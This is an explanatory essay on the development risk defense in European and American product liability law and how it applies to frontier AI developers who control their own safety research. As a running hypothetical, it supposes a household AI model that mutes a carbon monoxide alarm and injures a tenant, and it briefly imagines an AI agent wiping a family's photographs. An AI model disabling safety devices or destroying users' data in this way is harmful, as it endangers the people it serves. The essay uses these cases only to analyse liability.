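# Development risk defenses in product liability when frontier AI developers set the state of the art

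## What the defense is and why frontier AI tests it

Under European product liability law, a manufacturer whose defective product hurts someone normally has to pay, however careful it was. The development risk defense lets the manufacturer avoid paying if it can show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. Much of American law reaches a similar result by other routes. When European lawmakers argued over the defense in the 1970s and 1980s, they mainly had drugs and aircraft in mind, and universities and public regulators could study the hazards of those products too. With the most capable AI models, the few companies that would be the defendants do much of the safety research themselves, on systems that outsiders can examine only in part.

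### Negligence, strict liability and defect

In a 1938 English case, a Mr. Daniels bought lemonade from a Mrs. Tarbard, and he and his wife fell ill after drinking it. The bottle contained carbolic acid, and nobody ever explained how it got there. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Liability for Defective Products* (1975), a consultation paper on reforming British law, uses the case to show how the old rules worked. The couple sued the manufacturer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and lost because they could not prove that carelessness had put the acid in the bottle. Mr. Daniels recovered damages from the seller because he had a contract with her. His wife had not bought the lemonade, so she recovered no damages.

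Mrs. Daniels lost because she bore the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact. She had to show a careless act inside a factory whose workings she could not see. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage (causation). Under that rule, Mrs. Daniels would not have had to prove anything about the factory's cleaning routine, but she would still have needed evidence of the acid and of her illness, and some reason to blame the acid rather than something else she had consumed.

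The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also makes a defect easier to prove in obvious cases. If a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use, the court presumes it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption.

A product can be dangerous without being defective, like an ordinary glass bottle that could cut someone if it broke. Under the directive, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. American lawyers sort defects into three kinds, which Sharkey (2024) sets out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design. If the design itself makes the glass too thin to hold the pressure, every bottle has a design defect. If the bottles burst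 in hot cars and the label doesn't mention it, the claim is for failure to warn.

American courts apply full strict liability mainly to manufacturing defects. For designs, most courts weigh risk against usefulness, and for warnings they ask what was reasonable. Both tests reintroduce much of negligence law. This matters for AI because a model's dangerous tendency is present in every copy, so it will usually look like a design defect.

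### Which harms count

Product liability covers only some losses. The Law Commissions imagined a car with faulty steering that hits a pole carrying electricity to a factory. The crash injures a passenger, breaks the pole, wrecks the car and stops the factory's production. Under the 2024 directive, only the passenger would have a claim. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, here the car, and to property used only for professional purposes, here the pole. The factory's lost production is not covered either, because it is pure economic loss, a financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

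Injury includes medically recognized harm to psychological health. The 2024 text adds the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. It also treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. If an AI agent wiped a family's only copies of its photographs, the family could therefore have a claim. Wiping a company's customer records or losing a user's savings in bad trades would not create a claim under the directive, and neither would a breach of privacy or discrimination by itself, though claims under contract, negligence or other laws remain possible. These rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date set by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

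American product liability also centers on physical injury and property damage, and courts mostly leave purely financial loss to contract law. It is less certain under American law that a model is a "product". Courts have traditionally separated products from services and looked for a tangible object. Sharkey argues that they should instead consider whether the thing exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

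### Thalidomide and the danger nobody knew about

Strict liability would have resolved Mrs. Daniels's complaint, but it leaves a harder case. Suppose the lemonade company lines its bottles with a new plastic that passes every test known to science, and twenty years later researchers find that the plastic damages kidneys. The bottles were never as safe as people expected, but no one, in the company or outside it, could have discovered that at the time. Either the drinkers or the company must bear the loss.

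European lawmakers took up this question with the thalidomide disaster in mind. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness as well. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that companies marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before companies withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. Lord Allen of Abbeydale, who sat on Britain's Royal Commission on compensation for injury, told the House of Lords that the disaster was one of the main reasons for the commission (Hansard, *Products liability compensation*). He added that no court in the United Kingdom had ever found the manufacturers liable.

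Officials of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, first proposed that producers should pay in such cases. Their 1974 memorandum, which the Law Commissions printed as an appendix, uses thalidomide as its example of a "development loss", with "certain reservations relating to questions of fact". They reasoned that a producer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers through its prices, while an injured consumer has no way to spread it.

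Manufacturers replied that they would face unlimited liability for things they could not have known, and that for some products no insurer would cover the risk. Lord Allen called this argument "pretty powerful", then gave the counterargument that consumers should not have to serve as guinea pigs at their own expense. The Royal Commission and both Law Commissions opposed the defense. The 1985 directive was a compromise that included the defense but let each member state remove it. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, describes the defense as a reaction to thalidomide, though in the British debates the disaster was mostly an argument against it.

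The British government kept the defense anyway. Michael Howard, the responsible minister, cited innovation and the availability of insurance as the reasons, according to Hansard (1986). An opposition member objected that the thalidomide families would have received nothing under such a rule. Howard answered that nobody could say, because the case had settled before a court decided it.

The facts are in dispute. According to *The History of Thalidomide* and DRZE, a German reference center for bioethics, nobody had given thalidomide to pregnant animals before people took it. After the drug was withdrawn, George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, gave it to pregnant rabbits. About five months later he published a report of malformed young. The idea of such a test already existed. A 1954 study of another sedative, meprobamate, had included mating dosed rats and examining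 their offspring.

On the other side, *Are animal models predictive for humans?* quotes a specialist's review of later experiments in many strains and species, in which thalidomide caused malformations "only occasionally". A company that had run the tests in the 1950s might have picked the wrong animal and found nothing. Mice, then the usual choice, are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits. Neither work is neutral, since the first defends animal research and the second doubts its value for predicting harm to humans. Grünenthal maintains that it tested to the standards of its day, and Vargesson concludes that it remains unclear whether anyone could have prevented the disaster. Thalidomide is the standard example of an unknowable danger, but the danger may have gone undetected because nobody had looked for it.

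The EU defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. American courts use "state of the art" more loosely, to mean industry custom, what was technically feasible, or what was scientifically knowable. Grünenthal's appeal to the standards of its day is an argument from custom, which alone would not satisfy the EU test.

### What it means to discover a defect in a model

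Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on the material and tasks the company gives it. No engineer writes the resulting behavior line by line. An inspector can measure a bottle against its design drawing, but a model has no equivalent drawing, so people learn what it does mainly by running it.

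Before release, developers run evaluations, which are sets of tasks with scored results. They also do red-teaming, in which testers or other models try to provoke harmful behavior. If a model can operate a computer, they put it in a simulated workplace and watch what it does. Some of the more thorough tests need access that customers never get. A developer can switch off the safety filters, or train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability emerges. The developer can also compare versions saved during training and study the model's internal activity as it runs.

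Outside researchers can usually only send prompts to the released system and read its replies, unless the developer gives them more access. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, they can do much more, but they still lack the training records and usage logs. By contrast, anyone with thalidomide tablets and some rabbits could have tested the drug. William McBride, the Sydney obstetrician who suspected thalidomide in 1961, twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the expense.

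Testing continues after release. The developer collects complaints, searches usage records for signs of trouble, and can change the model or its filters. Sharkey compares this to medicines, where new risks almost always emerge once a larger and more varied population takes the drug. She argues that AI developers cannot regard their job as done once they have tested before release and filed the paperwork.

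A little arithmetic shows why release changes what a developer can know. Take a failure that occurs on average once in a million conversations, each independent of the rest. The chance that 10,000 test conversations reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. A hundred million conversations with the public would produce it about a hundred times. Red-teamers do better than this, because they hunt for failures instead of sampling at random, but they have to guess where to hunt. A defect can thus escape a fairly serious testing program and then sit in the developer's own logs soon after launch, for anyone with access who thinks to look.

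Discovering a defect in a model means finding conditions under which it behaves dangerously, and finding that it does so often or badly enough to fall short of the safety the public may expect. One strange reply would rarely show that. The discoverer doesn't need to know why the model fails, just as someone can know there is acid in the lemonade without knowing how it got there.

### The circularity problem

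Suppose a company sells a model that manages household equipment. After months of continuous use, a rare combination of stored memories leads the model to classify a carbon monoxide alarm as a nuisance and mute it, and the gas injures a tenant. Only a test that feeds the model months of simulated memory would have revealed the failure, and only the company had the access to run one, but it never did. In court, the company argues truthfully that no scientist anywhere knew of the failure and no publication hinted at it. The tenant replies that a single test would have exposed it, but she cannot run that test. If "knowledge" means only what somebody had already found out, the company benefits from not having looked. If it includes what the company could have found by looking, the defense fails, provided that the court can establish what the test would have shown. The circularity problem is that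 a defense for dangers nobody could discover depends on research the defendant controls. EU law helps the tenant by making the company prove the defense, but nearly all the relevant evidence is the company's own.

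## The European defense: text, case law and national exceptions

The case of the tenant and the muted carbon monoxide alarm would depend on one short clause. If the model reached the market before 9 December 2026, a European court would apply national law based on Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive. For a later model, it would apply national law based on Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The newer clause keeps the old test of what could be known but changes the date a court uses when applying it, and this change matters most for AI.

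### The two clauses side by side

| Element | Article 7(e), 1985 | Article 11(1)(e), 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the defense | "The producer" | Any "economic operator" that the directive makes liable |
| Who must prove it | The producer, "if he proves" | The defendant, "if that economic operator proves" |
| Which knowledge counts | "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" | "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" |
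| At what date | "at the time when he put the product into circulation" | When the product "was placed on the market or put into service", or, at a later date, "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control" |
| What that knowledge must have ruled out | Enabling "the existence of the defect to be discovered" | That "the defectiveness could be discovered" |

The company bears the burden of proving that nobody working with the best accessible knowledge could have found the defect, so if the experts leave the judge undecided, the tenant wins on this point. A company that instead argues the defect did not yet exist at release has to show only that this is "probable" under Article 11(1)(c). Article 11(1)(e), which contains the development risk defense, does not lower the standard of proof in this way.

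"Economic operator" covers importers, component makers and sometimes distributors as well as the manufacturer. If an appliance company builds the household system on a model licensed from a frontier developer, the tenant can sue the company over the whole product and the developer over the defective component. A court can hold either liable for the full loss, and both may plead the defense. The appliance company could not establish the defense by showing that it employed no AI researchers, because the test does not depend on what a particular defendant knew.

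The word "objective" has that effect. Recital 52, one of the directive's introductory explanatory statements, sets the standard at "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible". It is disputed how far a developer's unpublished results count as accessible.

The test in the clause is whether the defect "could be discovered", not whether anyone had discovered it. A company that shows no paper had ever reported a model muting an alarm could still fail this test if existing methods would have revealed the problem. If researchers already knew how to run a model through months of simulated memory, the absence of a published result proves little. Courts have also had to decide what discovering the defect means when people know of a danger in general but cannot detect it in the individual item, as with the infected blood in *A v National Blood Authority*, an English judgment reproduced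 in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*.

### Knowledge beyond the industry's own practice

The European Court of Justice introduced the word "objective", which does not appear in the 1985 clause, into the law in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997, C-300/95). The case was about whether Britain had copied the defense correctly into its Consumer Protection Act 1987. The British version depended on whether a producer "of products of the same description" could "be expected to have discovered the defect".

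The European Commission, which polices how member states apply EU law, raised six complaints about the Act in 1989. By the time it sued in 1995, it had dropped all but this one. It argued that the British wording turned strict liability back into negligence. A company that had taken the usual precautions of its trade could show fairly easily that neither it nor its competitors would have noticed the defect, but showing that nobody could have found it is much harder. The British government accepted that the test was objective but argued that the relevant knowledge was what producers of that class could be expected to have.

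The difference matters in practice for frontier AI. If every leading developer skips tests with long simulated memories, a standard based on what can be expected of developers in general would excuse all of them.

The European Court of Justice held that the defense depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, from any industry, and that the producer is presumed to be informed of it. The defense is "not specifically directed at the practices and safety standards in use" in the producer's sector. An AI developer would therefore have to take into account what alarm engineers know about nuisance alarms, even if no AI company had ever consulted one. The knowledge must also have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court acknowledged that this condition raised difficulties of interpretation and left them to national courts. Lawyers sometimes call the European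 rule the "state-of-the-art" defense, as Baird (2026) does in a survey for companies, but following industry custom is not enough to satisfy it.

The Commission nevertheless lost. The British Act put the burden of proof on the producer, did not limit which knowledge counted, and required judges to interpret it consistently with the directive. The Commission could not cite any British judgment that conflicted with the directive. According to *Commission v UK*, a summary by the British legal research institute BIICL, the Court's reasoning suggests that the Commission should have waited for a British court to apply the Act. The judgment therefore set a demanding European test but left in force a British provision whose wording suggests a softer one.

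Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General in the case, would have gone further. An Advocate General publishes a non-binding opinion to advise the Court before it decides. Tesauro argued that the state of knowledge includes more than the majority view among scientists, since ideas that most experts dismiss sometimes turn out to be right. In his view, once a single isolated opinion holds that a product may be dangerous, the risk is no longer unforeseeable and the manufacturer loses the defense. Under this test, once William McBride's suspicion of thalidomide was in print, a company could not have defended itself by showing that most doctors disagreed.

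The Court expressly approved what Tesauro had written about industry standards but did not mention isolated opinions, so his argument about them has only persuasive authority. The isolated-opinion test would be severe for AI developers, because researchers have published warnings about many ways models might fail. Much would depend on how specific a warning has to be. A warning that models with long memories will learn to suppress repetitive alerts comes close to identifying the tenant's defect, but a warning that advanced AI will behave unexpectedly is too general. If it were enough, no AI developer could ever use the defense.

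### Software and the moving date

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether it also covered software. The 2024 directive covers software whether it runs on a device, over a network or in the cloud (recital 13). A chatbot that people use through a website can therefore be a product even though nobody receives a copy. Free services are also covered if the company supplies them in the course of business.

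Lawmakers excluded "information", giving e-books, media files and bare source code as examples. They did not address text that a model generates in answer to a question, so developers could argue that a harmful answer is information rather than the operation of the product. That argument would not help the developer in the tenant's case, because the software itself muted the alarm.

The larger change is that, under Article 4 of the 2024 directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, itself or through someone else, even if it never does. A developer that runs its model on its own servers will therefore normally keep control until it retires the model, whereas a bottle manufacturer loses control of each bottle when it leaves the factory.

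Suppose the household model goes on sale on 1 March 2027 and the company updates it on the first of every month. At launch, no known method could have revealed the fault. On 10 June a university group publishes a way to feed a model several years of simulated memories in one afternoon. The tenant is injured on 20 September because the alarm was muted.

The 1985 clause would fix the date at 1 March, and the company would have a good defense. Under the 2024 clause, the June publication counts because the model was still within the company's control in September. By then the company had sent out three further updates, and it could have run the new test before any of them. If the gas had injured the tenant on 20 April instead, the defense would probably hold. The directive has no express rule that knowledge stops counting on the day of the injury, but a court would presumably disregard later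 discoveries because they could not have prevented the harm.

Now suppose that the August update introduced the fault. A manufacturer of an ordinary product can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that defense where the defect is due to software, or to a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. The development risk defense remains available, so the company may still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the new fault by 20 September.

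An update can also be so large that the law treats the result as a new product. The July update might be a "substantial modification" if it let a model that had managed only lights and blinds run the gas boiler. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the level of risk. Under recital 40, the modified model reaches the market on the day of the change, and the general ten-year limit on claims starts again. By the same logic, a model released in November 2026 could come under the new directive through a substantial modification in 2027, although the transitional article does not say so explicitly.

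The company's one remaining textual argument is that Article 11(1)(e) joins the date of release and the period of control with "or", so a defendant need only prove its case for one of them. The company would choose 1 March. But recital 52 refers only to the period of control. Article 7(2)(e), on whether a product is defective, likewise uses the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, if the manufacturer kept control after release. The later date also fits the lawmakers' stated reason, that digital technology lets manufacturers keep control after a sale. It is the better reading, but no court has yet had occasion to adopt it.

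The directive is harder to apply to models whose parameters anyone can download. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that releases a model commercially is covered, but it cannot force a user with a private copy to install a corrected version. Recital 51 protects a manufacturer from liability for a missing security update if the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The development risk defense has no comparable rule to limit how long new knowledge can count against a developer. Because the definition of control depends on the ability to *supply* updates, later knowledge may count against a developer that keeps publishing new versions, even for old copies.

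### How the bargain changed between 1976 and 2024

The European Commission at first wanted no development risk defense. Its *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976) made the producer liable "whether or not he knew or could have known of the defect" and explicitly extended liability to products that science would have regarded as safe when they went on sale. The Commission thought such cases "extremely rare" and defended the rule with the cost-spreading argument of the 1974 memorandum.

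In return, the Commission proposed that claims against producers expire after ten years. It wrote that unlimited liability for unknown dangers would be unreasonable because science keeps advancing. It likened a danger discovered later to an unavoidable accident, one of the "general hazards of life". The draft also capped a producer's total liability for personal injuries from identical defective articles at 25 million European units of account, which a British judge later put at about £15 or £16 million.

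The European Commission's *Amendment of the Proposal for a Council Directive* (1979) kept liability for unknowable defects, and by the following year it had drawn opposition. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard as *Product Liability*, Lord Fraser of Tullybelton said much of the criticism centered on the words "or could have known". The British government had just indicated it favored a "state of the art" defense. Lord Airedale believed the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament could not agree on the point. He sympathized with drug companies, which come under great pressure to release a promising medicine before every doubt is settled.

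The cap also drew criticism in that debate. Lord Fraser's committee had worked out that if total claims might exceed the limit, nobody could receive a final payment until the last claim was in, so a person injured in the first year might wait ten years for the money.

The 1985 compromise let each state decide whether to allow the defense and whether to cap liability, though any cap had to be at least 70 million euros (European Commission, 2000). It also kept the ten-year limit on liability, which the Commission had designed partly to compensate producers for liability for development risks, even though most producers no longer bore that liability.

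In its 1999 Green Paper, a consultation document, the Commission raised the possibility of abolishing the defense while defending the directive as a balanced compromise, and the defense remained. By September 2022, when it proposed a new directive, the Commission had reversed its 1976 position. The proposal extended the knowledge relevant to the defense to cover the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control, but it also dropped the states' option to remove the defense, so Finland and Luxembourg would have had to introduce one. During the negotiations, lawmakers restored the option in a narrower form, as Article 18.

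### When a state may remove the defense

Article 18 sets looser conditions for existing exceptions than for new ones. A state that already denies the defense may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission of the text of its rule by 9 December 2026, and it need not give reasons.

A state may introduce or change an exception only if the measure is limited to specific categories of products, serves a public interest and is proportionate. Recital 59 names public policy, public security and public health as public interests. A proportionate measure is suitable for its aim and goes no further than necessary. The state must send the draft and its justification to the Commission, which has six months to issue an opinion, taking account of any comments from other states. The state may act once the opinion arrives or the six months run out, even if the opinion is unfavorable, because it is not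 binding. The EU Court of Justice could still rule later that the measure broke the conditions.

A parliament that notified a draft on 4 January 2027 would therefore be free to pass it by early July at the latest. There is no closing date for new exceptions. A state can no longer abolish the defense for all products, as Finland did under the old rules, but it could try to abolish it for the most capable AI models. The directive does not define a "category of products", so a government might borrow one from the EU's AI Act, which singles out general-purpose models with systemic risk. It would have to explain why those models need the exception and why a milder measure would not be enough.

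Six states made notable exceptions under the 1985 directive. The last column gives each state's position in late summer 2026.

| State | Products without the defense under the old directive | Position on the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | All | Draft law keeps the full exclusion |
| Luxembourg | All | No known public progress |
| Spain | Medicines, and food for human consumption | No known public progress |
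| France | Products derived from the human body | Preparatory work, no published draft |
| Germany | Genetically engineered products; medicines under a separate liability law | Bill keeps the defense, except for genetic engineering products |
| Hungary | Medicines used as instructed | Law adopted, with a limit on the defense for medicines |

These choices reflect particular fears and scandals. Germany created its separate regime for medicines after thalidomide, and France adopted its exception after patients contracted HIV from blood products. France also tried to deny producers the defense for other products if a defect came to light within ten years and they took no suitable steps to prevent the harm. In 2002 the European Court of Justice held, in *Commission v France*, that the 1985 directive did not permit this condition. The 2024 directive now has much the same effect for software, because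 a developer that can still update its model is also judged against knowledge that emerges after release.

### National law as the new rules begin

A directive works mainly through national legislation, and much of that legislation was late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished legislating. Twelve states had published drafts, seven had begun work but not published a draft, and five had made no known public progress.

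Germany was among the most advanced of the countries with drafts. Its bill was in parliament, and adoption was expected in the autumn. The government aimed to copy the directive closely. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), an earlier survey by another law firm, also reports that Germany would keep the defense except for genetic engineering products. A German court hearing the tenant's claim under that bill would therefore let the developer plead the defense. The Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Czech drafts also kept it.

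France was further behind. It had set up a working group of ministries and consulted interested parties, according to Reed Smith, but it had no public draft. If a state misses the deadline for turning the new directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. They would have to rely on the existing national rules, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as their wording allows. A French judge might be able to read "product" as including a hosted AI model, but it would be harder to read a clause that fixes knowledge at the moment of release as covering all later updates. The injured person might then have a claim against the state for its delay, but that would be a poor substitute for a claim against the developer.

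Great Britain has kept the 1987 Act, whose wording the Commission challenged, since the United Kingdom left the EU. Northern Ireland must implement the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there by June 2026.

Neither survey identifies a state that had removed, or proposed to remove, the defense specifically for software or AI. The clearest exception for AI developers comes from an older, general rule in Finland, which has long denied the defense for every kind of product. Software is a product under the new directive, so a frontier developer could not rely on the defense there. A developer might object that applying the Finnish exclusion to software is a new measure, which would have to meet the stricter conditions of Article 18. The article does not settle the point, but Finland's rule never depended on a list of products, which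 weighs against the objection.

A developer cannot avoid the Finnish rule by having its offices elsewhere. Under the EU's rules on which country's law applies, a product liability claim normally follows the law of the place where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there. If the same update muted the same alarm in Helsinki and Berlin, the developer could escape liability to the German tenant by proving that nobody could have discovered the fault, but it could not use that defense against the Finnish tenant. The Finnish tenant would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link.

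## The American rules: custom, feasibility and knowability

If the alarm had gone silent in Newark, Los Angeles or Billings, the tenant's lawyer would have had no single clause to rely on, because product liability in the United States is mostly state law, which judges made case by case and legislatures have since amended. Lawyers in every state argue about the "state of the art", and the outcome of the tenant's case could depend on whether the court takes that term to mean custom, feasibility or knowability.

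### One alarm, three answers

Suppose that when the company released its household model, no developer tested models with months of stored memory, and none blocked its model from muting safety alarms. An engineer could have written a fixed rule outside the model in a few days to keep the carbon monoxide alarm on regardless of the model's output. No method then known could have revealed that the model would come to treat the alarm as a nuisance.

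If state of the art means custom, the company wins, because it did what its competitors did. If it means feasibility, the company loses, because a safer product was possible and cheap. If it means knowability, the company wins, because the danger was not knowable at the time of release. If a university had published a way to simulate long memories a month before the release, the danger would have been knowable and the company would lose on that ground, even though industry custom was the same.

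A danger can be well known but impossible to remove. The usual example is the early rabies vaccine, which fairly often did serious harm but protected people against a fatal disease. Its maker could argue that nothing safer was feasible, but not that the danger was unknowable.

Judges have often conflated these meanings of "state of the art." A footnote in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982) quotes an earlier ruling in which the phrase covered both "the common practice and standards in the industry" and any other design within practical and technological limits.

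Custom alone has been a weak defense since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither captain heard the weather reports that persuaded other tugs to take shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new and available device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

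American courts still admit custom as evidence of what was reasonable, but after *Hooper*, a failure shared by every frontier developer does not automatically excuse any of them. The decision helps a plaintiff less when the dispute is over whether the risk was knowable, because radios were on sale in 1928 and the danger storms posed to barges was well known.

### The courts divide over unknowable dangers

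The modern American rules start with section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. It is not binding until a state adopts it. Section 402A made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, but its comment on warnings required a seller to warn of a danger only if the seller knew of it, or should have known through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight".

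In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp.* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held several makers of asbestos insulation strictly liable for an industrial worker's illness. Over 33 years, he had developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a rare cancer. The makers had not tested their products for harmful effects and had ignored research that had been public for more than thirty years. The court held a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, who keeps up with the science and also tests the product, doing more research when the product is more dangerous. Under that rule, an AI developer would have to test its own models as well as follow published research.

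The makers in *Borel* lost because an expert could have known of the danger. *Beshada* addressed the harder question of whether makers are liable for a danger no expert could have known about. It combined six lawsuits by asbestos workers and the families of workers who had died, with exposures going back perhaps as far as the 1930s. The manufacturers contended that until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos endangered only textile-mill workers, who breathed far more dust than people handling insulation. A federal judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could be charged with knowledge from the mid-1930s. The New Jersey judges assumed that the manufacturers were right about the facts but still unanimously refused them the state-of-the-art defense.

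The New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and a product can be unsafe even if nobody knows it. New Jersey already made manufacturers pay for dangers they had missed without being careless, as long as someone could have discovered them. The court borrowed a question from the legal scholar Page Keeton, who asked why a company that must pay for a risk only "some genius" could have discovered should not also pay for an equal risk that nobody could have discovered. The manufacturers replied that no company can build an unforeseeable danger into its prices, so the public would bear the cost through generally higher insurance premiums. The court saw some truth in this but preferred it to leaving the cost with the sick.

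The rest of the opinion's reasoning could also apply to frontier AI. The manufacturers had treated the level of scientific knowledge as outside their control. The court answered that the state of the art is "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research", so a company that has to pay for undiscovered hazards has a reason to look for them. The court also defined a danger as knowable if a scientist could have found it with the research and tests available at the time, even if no scientist had.

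But a company that had spent too little on safety in earlier years would still benefit from that definition, because better tests might have existed if it had spent more. To avoid this circularity problem, a jury would have to decide how much the manufacturers should have spent, then listen to experts in the history of science speculate about what researchers would have discovered with the money. The judges in this 1982 asbestos case thought this so hard to do in a courtroom that the difficulty was itself a reason to strike out the defense.

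Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its earlier position. Carol Ann Feldman had gray teeth. Her father, a pharmacist and doctor, said he had given her the antibiotic Declomycin about seven times or more between the autumn of 1960, when she was a baby, and the end of 1963. The manufacturer, Lederle, argued that nobody knew the drug could discolor teeth when the company sent out its literature without a warning.

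The evidence shows that knowledge of a risk can emerge piecemeal and remain disputed. In 1956 a researcher reported that tetracycline, a drug of the same family, collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described dark staining in the teeth of 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had received massive doses. The plaintiff's expert thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert answered that only controlled studies could have settled the matter, and that permanent teeth developing in 1959 would have taken two and a half years to come through.

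The court held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about. It wrote that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court did not overrule *Beshada* but confined it to its circumstances, and three judges (Handler, Pollock and O'Hern) joined the opinions in both cases. The New Jersey courts still restated the *Beshada* rule in a 2020 asbestos case.

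*Feldman* restored the defense in a form that is hard to use. The company is treated as knowing all the reliable information it could reasonably have obtained, not just published science. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients can be enough to require a warning. The company must also prove that the information was unavailable. The court reasoned that the manufacturer is the expert, often tests the product itself, and sells it for profit. All of that is true of a frontier developer, which also has its own usage logs.

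Lederle's position was especially weak for 1963. In November 1962, it had proposed to the Food and Drug Administration that all its tetracyclines carry a warning. The agency agreed to warnings for the other drugs but saw practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin. Lederle received complaints from eight doctors in 1963 but did not add the Declomycin warning until December. The court found overwhelming evidence that the company had known enough to warn by mid-November 1962, and it ordered a new trial.

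California also made liability for a missing warning depend on knowability, but it put the burden of proof on the injured person. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, alleged that asbestos had scarred his lungs. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court let the manufacturers present evidence that nobody could have known of the risk at the concentrations involved. The court reasoned that without this limit a manufacturer would become the insurer of everyone who used its product, and it doubted that manufacturers could buy insurance against unknowable hazards. It also observed that if any warning were a complete defense, manufacturers would escape liability with warnings too broad to be useful. A notice under a chat window that the model can make mistakes is open to the same objection.

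Under *Anderson*, a plaintiff must show that the risk was known or knowable under the best science and medicine generally accepted at the time. This rule is more lenient to manufacturers than Advocate General Tesauro's view in the European case that a single isolated opinion could defeat the defense. It is stricter than negligence in one respect. If scientists know of a danger but the company's own tests contradict them, the company is still strictly liable even though it may have acted reasonably in not warning. The California Supreme Court later applied the rule to prescription drugs.

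The difference in burden matters most when the expert evidence is evenly balanced. On that evidence, a tenant who claimed that the household model needed a warning would win on knowability in Newark, under *Feldman*, but lose on it in Los Angeles.

Two of the California judges wrote separately in *Anderson*. Justice Broussard stressed that the ruling covered only missing warnings. A plaintiff can argue instead that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and then it may not matter what anybody could have known. He cited the case of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from the ordinary use of a tampon. The trial judge in that case had properly refused to instruct the jury about unknowable dangers. However, *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of all states have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations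 test. Justice Mosk would have excluded state-of-the-art evidence whenever the plaintiff could prove that the manufacturer actually knew of the danger.

The Montana Supreme Court rejected the defense altogether in *Sternhagen v. Dow Co* (1997). Charles Sternhagen worked for a crop-spraying business in the summers of 1948 to 1950, later became a radiologist, and was diagnosed with cancer in 1981. His estate blamed the herbicide 2,4-D. The manufacturers disputed the link and argued that neither they nor medical science had reason to suspect one when he was spraying. A federal court asked the Montana court whether state law allowed the second argument, and it unanimously said no. In strict liability cases, Montana courts would treat a manufacturer as if it knew its product's dangers, even those it could not have discovered.

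The companies objected that this amounted to absolute liability. The Montana Supreme Court replied that the estate still had to prove a defect, trace it to the defendants and show that it had caused the cancer. The court ruled as it did partly on the ground that manufacturing had become so complex and secretive that an injured person could almost never prove carelessness. The judges knew that most states disagreed, and they declined to follow a draft of the new Restatement.

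### What the Third Restatement requires

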